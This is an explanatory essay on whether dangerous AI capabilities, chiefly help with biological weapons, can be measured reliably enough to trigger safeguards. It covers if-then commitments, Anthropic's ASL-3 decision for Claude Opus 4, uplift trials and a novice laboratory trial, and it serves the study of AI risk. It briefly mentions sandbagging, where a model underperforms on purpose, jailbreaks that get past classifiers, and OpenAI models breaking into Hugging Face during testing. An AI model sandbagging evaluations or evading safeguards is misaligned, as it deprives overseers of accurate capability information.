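# Can dangerous AI capabilities be measured well enough to trigger safeguards?

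## What a capability trigger asks of a measurement

A capability trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model can do a specified dangerous task, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first policy built on such rules in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and helped develop the idea behind these policies.

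The documents differ in name and detail, but they all promise that if a model can do X, the developer will hold it back until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky explained this "if-then commitment" in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. He wrote as a supporter and had worked with METR on the idea. He has also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and so has a financial interest in the company.

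His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the skills to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model with the same knowledge would extend those skills to anyone with access to it. Karnofsky put the line where a model would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience, a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Past that line, the developer may offer the model only where a determined user reliably fails to extract the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

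### From harm to safeguard

The reasoning behind the promise starts with a harm, here a deliberate epidemic or a chemical attack. A threat model explains how an AI system could help cause it. In this case, a lack of expertise stops most attackers, and the AI system could provide that expertise. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached the threshold, so evaluators look for an indicator, a test result or other observation that they treat as evidence. The trigger is the rule that requires the developer to act when evaluators find the indicator. The developer must then apply safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection of its weights.

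The indicator is what gets measured, but a test can only be as definite as the threshold behind it, and most thresholds are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's threshold for weapons as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, which leaves open how much help is significant. The review found a number attached to only one of Anthropic's thresholds, and no explanation of how the company would measure it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that companies often don't specify whether they have a novice or an expert user in mind. It also criticises comparing each new model with earlier AI systems, since a series of small steps can then look acceptable however large the total change.

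The numbers needed to link a threshold to the harm are also scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common thresholds from expected harm. For biology, it still lacks expert estimates of uplift at each stage of an attack, where uplift means how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes what evaluators assume when they turn a threat model into a test. They assume that they have thought of every route to the harm, and that a dangerous model could not fail the proxy, the safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. They also assume adequate elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the best a model can do. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a low score does not show that the model is safe.

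### Four demands on the indicator

An indicator that triggers a duty to act has to be reliable, early, unambiguous and relevant. A test can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) collected evidence that capability tests often fail this standard. Subtle changes in prompt format had moved the scores of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points, and Anthropic had seen accuracy shift by about five points after changes as small as relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1). If a trigger is set at 60 percent and a model scores near 60, the layout of the questions decides whether the safeguards go on, and a developer in a hurry can choose a layout that keeps them off. Anthropic was still warning in November 2026 that evaluations can be difficult to reproduce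 and that results can change with the arrangement of the answer options, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

The warning must also come before the danger begins, which is earlier for some dangers than for others. A finding before release is early enough to guard against misuse by customers. It may be too late to guard against theft, since a thief can take an unreleased model, or against a model that acts harmfully on its own, since it could do so during training. Developers therefore watch for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways this can fail. The model may gain both the precursor and the dangerous ability between two scheduled tests. The two may also appear together because a third factor produces both,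 in which case more frequent testing would not help.

Short testing periods make this worse. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers got days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single shared connection with a usage cap. It also noted that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, so the testing was itself dangerous.

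An indicator is unambiguous if outsiders would agree on what it means. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, imagined a chief executive whose model passes one biology test after another. After each pass, a critic can object that real laboratory work is harder, or that a layperson would not know what to ask. OpenAI's early study of biological risk treated an expert's score of at least 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of increased concern, but OpenAI noted that it had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily. When people can't agree on what a score means, the company that would pay for the safeguards decides. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observed that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it conceded that its thresholds had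 proved ambiguous.

Relevance means that the indicator tracks the harm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, calls this construct validity, meaning that high scores should go with high real-world performance and low scores with poor performance. Righetti's post gives an example from 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute gave models biology questions designed so that a web search would not answer them, and the models did as well as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look things up. The start-up Future House instead asked models to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, and the models fell well below the level of a PhD researcher (though the human experts could use tools and the models could not). Both tests bear on the same threat, but the first suggests more danger than the second, so a developer that ran only one would miss the conflicting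 evidence.

The demands also conflict. Karnofsky's primer ranks the possible tests by how closely they resemble the danger. The closest is an experiment that nobody may run, in which novices with a model and a budget try to build and release the weapon. Laboratory tasks that imitate the hardest steps with a harmless organism rank second, followed by trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, to show where advice helps most. Simple question sets rank last. Evaluators mostly used them because they are quick, cheap and easy to repeat, but they resemble the danger least. A laboratory study comes much closer, but it takes so long that the developer may have a newer model by the time it finishes.

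### Ruling out and ruling in

A trigger can fail in two ways. In a missed detection, the developer treats a model above the threshold as if it were below and releases it without the safeguards it needs. In a false alarm, the developer applies those safeguards to a model below the threshold, which costs money, delays useful products and gets in the way of legitimate users such as biologists. One error is usually more harmful than the other, which affects where the trigger should be set.

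Missed detections and false alarms have different causes. A test can miss a capability because of weak elicitation or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Memorisation can cause false alarms, since a model may pass a test because the questions were in its training data.

Evidence that guards against one error does little to guard against the other. Suppose a test is strictly easier than the dangerous task, so that any model capable of the task can pass it. A model that fails is below the threshold, provided that the evaluators drew out its best performance, so the test can rule the capability out. A model that passes may still be far from capable of the dangerous task. Ruling the capability in requires a test that only models with the dangerous ability can pass, and building and running such a test will be nearly as hard as causing the harm itself. Righetti called the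 usual tests one-directional for this reason.

The proviso about best performance is hard to meet. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can establish an upper limit, since better prompts or tools may later turn a failure into a success. They cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, initially exploited 5 percent of the memory flaws of one type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Evaluators would need to find the true limit of a model that might act on its own, but for misuse they only have to be better than attackers at bringing out an ability.

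Ruling out a dangerous capability also gets harder as models improve. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described the "inability argument" that developers then relied on. They gave a model harder and harder tasks until it failed, then concluded that it was below the threshold. Painter saw such tasks becoming scarce. His colleagues had spent months building AI research problems that take a human expert eight hours, and models already did about as well as experts did in their first two hours.

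A strong model can therefore pass every easy test and the developer still cannot tell whether it is dangerous. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a developer who cannot turn a threshold into a single score should bracket it with a lower score that prompts a fresh assessment and an upper score that serves as a conservative commitment. Righetti wanted a test hard enough to settle the matter. Non-experts would each get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. Even with such a test, he asked whether a 5 percent success rate would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50 percent.

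### Karnofsky's six candidates

Companies had published capability thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) set five conditions for such a threshold, which he called a "tripwire". It must be based on a plausible threat model. The safeguards it triggers must be hard enough to need advance preparation, because a company can adopt easy ones at once. The potential damage without the safeguards must be very high, which he took to mean a real possibility of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The capability must be described concretely enough to guide a test, and it must be one that could emerge fairly soon.

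He drew up the list by talking with company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts, then roughly estimating damages and redrafting several times. He paired each candidate with a "limit eval", the hardest test that someone could in principle run within a year or so and use to make a decision.

| Candidate ability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks as difficult as the real steps, against a control group without the model |
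| Raise modest state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team of 2023 | People with second-tier expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top specialists |
| Raise a modest state's cyber operations to the level of leading intelligence services | Cyber staff of matching skill attack partners who have agreed to it |
| Greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and evaluators check whether their rate of finds rises |
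| Greatly cut the cost of professional persuasion | Persuasion experts design an AI campaign and test it on randomised volunteers against traditional methods |
| Do the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly accelerate AI progress | Models attempt tasks from real research work, and developers watch for faster progress in general |

These tests do well on relevance but less well on other criteria. Research tasks can take months, and a developer that waits for AI progress to accelerate learns of the danger only after it has begun. Several descriptions depend on the word "dramatically", for which Karnofsky offered only illustrative figures. He also thought the argument that the two cyber abilities could cause damage was probably weaker than the argument for some of the others.

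His rule for interpreting a pass is more useful than the list. A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But the developer would have no practical way left to find out, so it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act accordingly.

### Early hopes and doubts, 2024 to early 2025

The idea won support because people with opposite forecasts could agree to it. Those who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, and those who thought the danger remote would have to do little beyond testing. Painter added that he had seen managers hire people to build safeguards once missing ones could delay the next model. In November 2024, the news site Transformer called the commitments a neat, evidence-based approach but judged it premature to write particular ones into law.

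Much of the doubt came from people who wanted the scheme to work. In January 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models itself, compared the field to the early days of aviation and said it lacked the statistical guarantees that engineers give for aircraft. Karnofsky granted that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous ability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart went further and proposed that regulators halt development wherever a company could not justify the assumptions behind its tests. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy said in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policies had given them, and offered grants of up to $5 million for better ones.

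These judgements applied to the tests and models of the time. In February 2025, Painter concluded that developers should prepare to concede that a model has the dangerous ability and to prove that their controls hold anyway. He feared they would move too slowly and still be making "half-spirited efforts" to show that their models lacked the ability after the models had gained it.

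## Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without a firm finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had designed these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could help amateurs obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not clearly rule it out, so it called the step a "precautionary, provisional action" in its *System Card* (2025), a report on its pre-release tests. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed under the previous standard, ASL-2.

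### The threshold and the burden of proof

The threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, defined it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for instance) to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The attackers were assumed to have funding and up to a year, but to start without specialist expertise. Anthropic admitted in footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to act.

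Under this policy, Anthropic could keep a model under ASL-2 only by making a positive case that the model was far enough below the Capability Threshold. The company had to identify the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills they required. Those tests had to use versions of the model without safety training, along with the prompts, tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could obtain. Anthropic also had to forecast how far scores would rise before the next round of testing. It promised that if it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4.

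This clause moves the burden of proof. If a trigger depends on a positive finding, a developer that is unsure can keep the weaker safeguards, and one with poor tests may never find anything. Anthropic's clause requires the stronger safeguards when there is doubt, so a developer with poor tests has to adopt safeguards it may not need. How strict the clause is depends on the people who apply it, because the policy gave no number for how far below the threshold a model had to be. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

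It is unclear whether Anthropic chose to apply the higher standard to Claude Opus 4 or was obliged to. Its announcement said that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests a choice, but also acknowledged that the policy requires the higher standard for any model that the company has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown a need. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to improve them with use. When the tests of Opus 4 proved inconclusive, the policy required safeguards that Anthropic had already decided to use, which partly explains the ambiguity.

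### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic ran its own tests only for biology. It left chemical risks to government institutes and nuclear risks to an American agency, whose results it does not publish. It tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including some that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The report for the company's decision-makers included every version's scores, which is a sensible guard against weak elicitation.

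The closest thing to a direct measurement was an uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers and was published that July, credited only Anthropic with one.

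Anthropic had decided in advance that it would see significant additional risk if people with the model scored at least five times as well as the control group, and that it would consider the risk acceptable if they scored up to 2.8 times as well. The control group averaged 25 percent (plus or minus 13 points), the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent (plus or minus 13) and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent (plus or minus 11). Anthropic put the ratios at 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

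The result for Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower bar, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the threshold out, and the arithmetic supports that judgement. With a control score of 25 percent, the Opus 4 group would have reached the lower bar at 70 percent, only seven points above its actual score and well inside the margin of 13. If both averages could fall anywhere in their ranges, the ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range includes both of Anthropic's bars, 2.8 and 5. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 0.8 to 4.4, which includes the lower bar. The groups were too small to show precisely where a model falls relative to these bars.

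In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis published by the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that the upper bar of five times 25 percent is 125 percent. Unless the rubric allowed scores above 100 percent, no model could have reached this level, which Anthropic had called worrying. With scores capped at 100 percent, the trial could help to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but could never show that one had.

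Even the better plans would have failed, because every participant made at least one critical error. A written plan also leaves out the hands-on skill, materials and persistence that a real attack needs. Anthropic therefore called such trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, and said it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. A later randomised trial put novices in a laboratory.

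### The other biology tests

The other tests had levels of their own, and the results pointed in different directions.

| Test | Level set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Position of Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times control; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | Below the lower bar, within the margin of error |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% | Above the rule-in bar |
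| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%; rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% | Between the bars |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Past the bar, like Sonnet 3.7 before it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Expert level or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | Below |
| Evading DNA screening | A working design for at least one pathogen that gets past several screening methods | None | None | Below |
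| General laboratory questions | Human level in all four parts | Three parts | Close to human level in three parts | Below |

The long virology tasks caused the most concern. The model had to work through the design of a virus and the laboratory procedures for making it, and it succeeded only if it got every subtask right. Anthropic reported the best score from five attempts. It had divided the scale into scores that ruled the threshold out, scores that ruled it in and a middle zone that called for more evaluation (the company's 2026 policy would use the term "zone of ambiguity"). Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on the first task and scored in the middle zone on the second. Anthropic wrote only that the scores raised its level of concern. It did not treat the first score as decisive, although it had said in advance that such a score would count as evidence of crossing the threshold.

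There were reasons not to apply the safeguards. On the 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had matched or beaten the experts on 18. Anthropic considered this test unreliable because the grades depended on human judgement. In the DNA test, the models could design fragments that would assemble into a virus or fragments that would evade synthesis companies' screening, but no design did both.

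The image-based virology test had stopped being useful for a different reason. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts' average, so a pass by Opus 4 added little. Anthropic called the test saturated, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best model score at the time was 43.8 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement. So the test could still track progress, but it could no longer rule out the threshold at the level Anthropic had chosen.

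The expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, had no numerical threshold. Deloitte staff with long biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models and wrote a report on whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found substantially greater risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the route to a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. That observation is hard to turn into a score, but it may have influenced the decision more than the quizzes did.

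### Why Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold, although it noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Sonnet 3.7's ratio in the planning trial was 1.53 on the updated rubric. Sonnet 4 scored only a little higher, and Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic therefore ruled out the CBRN-3 threshold for Sonnet 4 as well.

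The virology results support this less clearly. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both long tasks, so neither score ruled the threshold out. Anthropic said the model remained below the *rule-in* level, which is a weaker claim than the clause requires. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

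The case for Sonnet 4 therefore depended heavily on its resemblance to a model that Anthropic had already cleared. Comparing each new model with an earlier one can miss a large change that builds up over several models. Anthropic recognised this problem in the same round of testing, when the new models scored about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on a set of creative biology questions. It declined to treat that result as strong evidence because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect". The decision on Sonnet 4 may well have been right, but it and the decision on Opus 4 were both judgements about mixed evidence, and they led to different safeguards.

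Anthropic was more confident that neither model needed ASL-4, the standard for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the level that would have raised doubt about this. A bioengineering expert spent two days with Opus 4 and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

### The price of caution

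Anthropic added two kinds of protection for Claude Opus 4. The first was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first Anthropic applied them only to biological weapons. Their main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences and let an attacker extract a long chain of instructions. The classifiers blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran its harmful biology prompts. Skilled testers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it had found ways to fix.

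The second was better protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief who has to copy them slowly is easier to catch.

The burdens of the safeguards are harder to add up. The classifiers need extra computing power, an amount Anthropic described as moderate. They also sometimes block legitimate questions, which Anthropic called inevitable but expected to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It offered exemptions to vetted organisations so that scientists with good reasons could still get answers. Anthropic estimated in its policy that the security standard would take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Most of these burdens do not depend on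 whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, since a company that expected to need the same protections for its next model would have had to build them anyway.

Anthropic wrote that it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It does not appear to have published a conclusion either way. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers an updated version of the model, lists biology tests for ruling out ASL-4 and some "additional ASL-3 automated evaluations". Testing therefore continued, but the main question was now whether ASL-4 could be ruled out. In a later account of the decision, Anthropic still called it precautionary and said it had been unable to rule the danger out. By June 2026 the classifiers were running on all its recent frontier models.

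This silence may be partly because an answer would have had little practical value. Newer, stronger models soon followed, and a finding that Opus 4 was safe would not have helped show that they were safe too. But an answer would have shown whether the May 2025 alarm was false, and so how far to trust the tests behind it.

### CB-1 and CB-2 in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and closely follows the old CBRN-3 wording. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the policy, CB-1 also requires that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers help with new kinds of weapon. The new policy also put less weight on sorting tests into rule-out and rule-in.

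Later trials did not make CB-1 much easier to measure. *CB Threat Models* concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had likely crossed it. Companion notes, published as *Section 2*, report a virology trial in which average scores were 27 percent in the control group and 68 percent with Mythos Preview, a ratio of about 2.5. That is almost exactly the ratio for Opus 4 a year earlier, and it would again have been under the old bar of 2.8. The tasks differed, so the similar ratios are not evidence that the models were equally dangerous, but they illustrate how little a ratio can show when the control group already scores a quarter of the marks. The count of critical errors was more informative. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, against 6.6 for people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

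Attention then shifted to CB-2, and its threshold changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* recorded that the earlier text had focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May.

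The hardest case so far came twelve days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it does not cross CB-2. The company conceded that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That statement would have come close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold under the earlier wording, which focused on helping capable teams. Under the new wording, a model can help such a team significantly and remain below the threshold as long as it cannot replace the best experts.

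Anthropic put safeguards on the model anyway. It gave Mythos 5 only to a few vetted partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights plus extra classifiers for biology, chemistry and cyber security. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch post that it had tuned these classifiers to be "stricter than would be ideal" and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the successor model, broadly agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but criticized how Anthropic had reached that verdict. The decision depended mostly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had two or three hours to model and design RNA sequences, while the model had one million tokens, about $50 at Fable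 5.1's price. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They also objected that Anthropic had not asked anyone outside the company to check its chemical and biological findings before release.

Anthropic has since made the same pair of judgements about Claude Opus 5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. As in 2025, Anthropic says only that it "treats" these models as having the ability, which avoids claiming to have proved that they do.

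### Whether Anthropic kept its promise

One objection to treating a model as though it had crossed a threshold, without saying whether it did, is that outsiders cannot tell which of the developer's other commitments now apply. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before Opus 4, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels. Had the commitment still been in force, Anthropic could have argued that it did not yet apply because Opus 4 had not reached ASL-3.

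But the clause exists for such cases. Proof takes time, and Anthropic noted that it takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. A company that waited for proof would be selling an unprotected model in the meantime. Ho and Berg did not think that existing tests strongly showed that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but the tests left the danger plausible, so they found the activation "largely justified". OpenAI has since made its own precautionary designations.

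The reply is convincing for Opus 4, because Anthropic had said it would act if it could not rule out the threshold, and it did. CB-2 is a harder case, because the company added safeguards against novel weapons while judging that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* argued that the difficulty of measurement biases such verdicts towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would push them back towards caution. In 2025, Anthropic applied the stronger standard because it could not rule out the lower threshold, but in 2026 it judged the higher threshold "not crossed" while admitting that the judgement was unclear.

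Outsiders can check whether a company has switched on its classifiers far more easily than they can check whether a model could help to build a weapon. The clause is useful partly because it ties the duty to something visible. But outsiders also need to know when the company should have invoked the clause and did not. They would most want to examine the case of Sonnet 4, which had two virology scores in the middle zone and no ASL-3 safeguards, and where the policy left the decision to Anthropic.

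## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices in biology

None of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 showed whether a beginner could use its advice at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to work on a set of tasks. About half could use leading AI models, including Opus 4, and the rest had only the internet. The researchers then compared how many in each group completed the tasks.

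The team worked for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had called in 2024 for a harder and more realistic version of such an experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from a biological field, so many already knew something about the subject. The organisers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned each person to a group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except in their access to AI, so any difference in results is likely due to AI or chance.

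The internet group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and forums, but could not post questions, and the organisers blocked chatbots. The AI group had the same resources plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which could have blocked some answers and hidden how much the models could help.

The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team treated growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus as the core tasks, and its main measure was the share of people who completed all three.

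Staff taught participants only about safety. Each task had a goal but no instructions, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its main measure before the trial began. It later switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers and lowered the pass mark for virus production, but it made both changes before the analysts knew who had used AI.

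### Few people finished

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports results for single tasks, most of which lean towards the group with AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
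| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells. The difference between the groups just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 62.5 percent without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one may look significant by chance.

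Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to lead on later steps too. The pattern still suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even though it did not help more of them finish the tasks.

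### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A significance test shows whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. If it could, there may be no true effect, or the study may be too small to detect one. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site pointed out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

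Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The team expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than the experts and the pilot tests had suggested, and so few people finished them that the trial had less power than planned.

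Five people in the internet group succeeded, so under the trial's test at least 13 in the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant. If AI truly doubled the success rate, to about 13 percent, a group of 77 would on average contain only ten successes. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, a trial of this size would detect a doubling only about three times in ten.

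To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, a common standard, the trial would have needed a true success rate with AI of roughly 22 percent, more than three times the base rate. Hong and colleagues give somewhat more favourable figures, with a 73 percent chance of detection if AI tripled the odds of success (a rate of about 17 percent) and 36 percent if it doubled them (about 12 percent), so even by their estimate the trial would probably have missed a doubling.

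A standard approximation gives the sample that a doubling would need. With success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people in each group is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false positive in a test for improvement only, and 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power. For rates of 6.6 and 13.2 percent, the square bracket comes to 0.176 and the squared difference to 0.0044, so n is about 250 per group. The exact test the team used is stricter when successes are rare, which raises n to about 280. A trial that could reliably detect a doubling would need around 560 people in total, nearly four times as many as took part.

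To get more out of their data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about the effect and updates them with the results. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks are related but not identical, and allowed for some people being better than others at everything. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The model gives a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 percent probability that it is above 1. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) The estimate for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

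The team added this analysis because the main one had so little statistical power. The added analysis depends on the tasks having enough in common that results on one are evidence about the others. It suggests that a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, is unlikely for these people and these models, but a moderate benefit or no benefit is still quite possible.

### What the cheaper tests leave out

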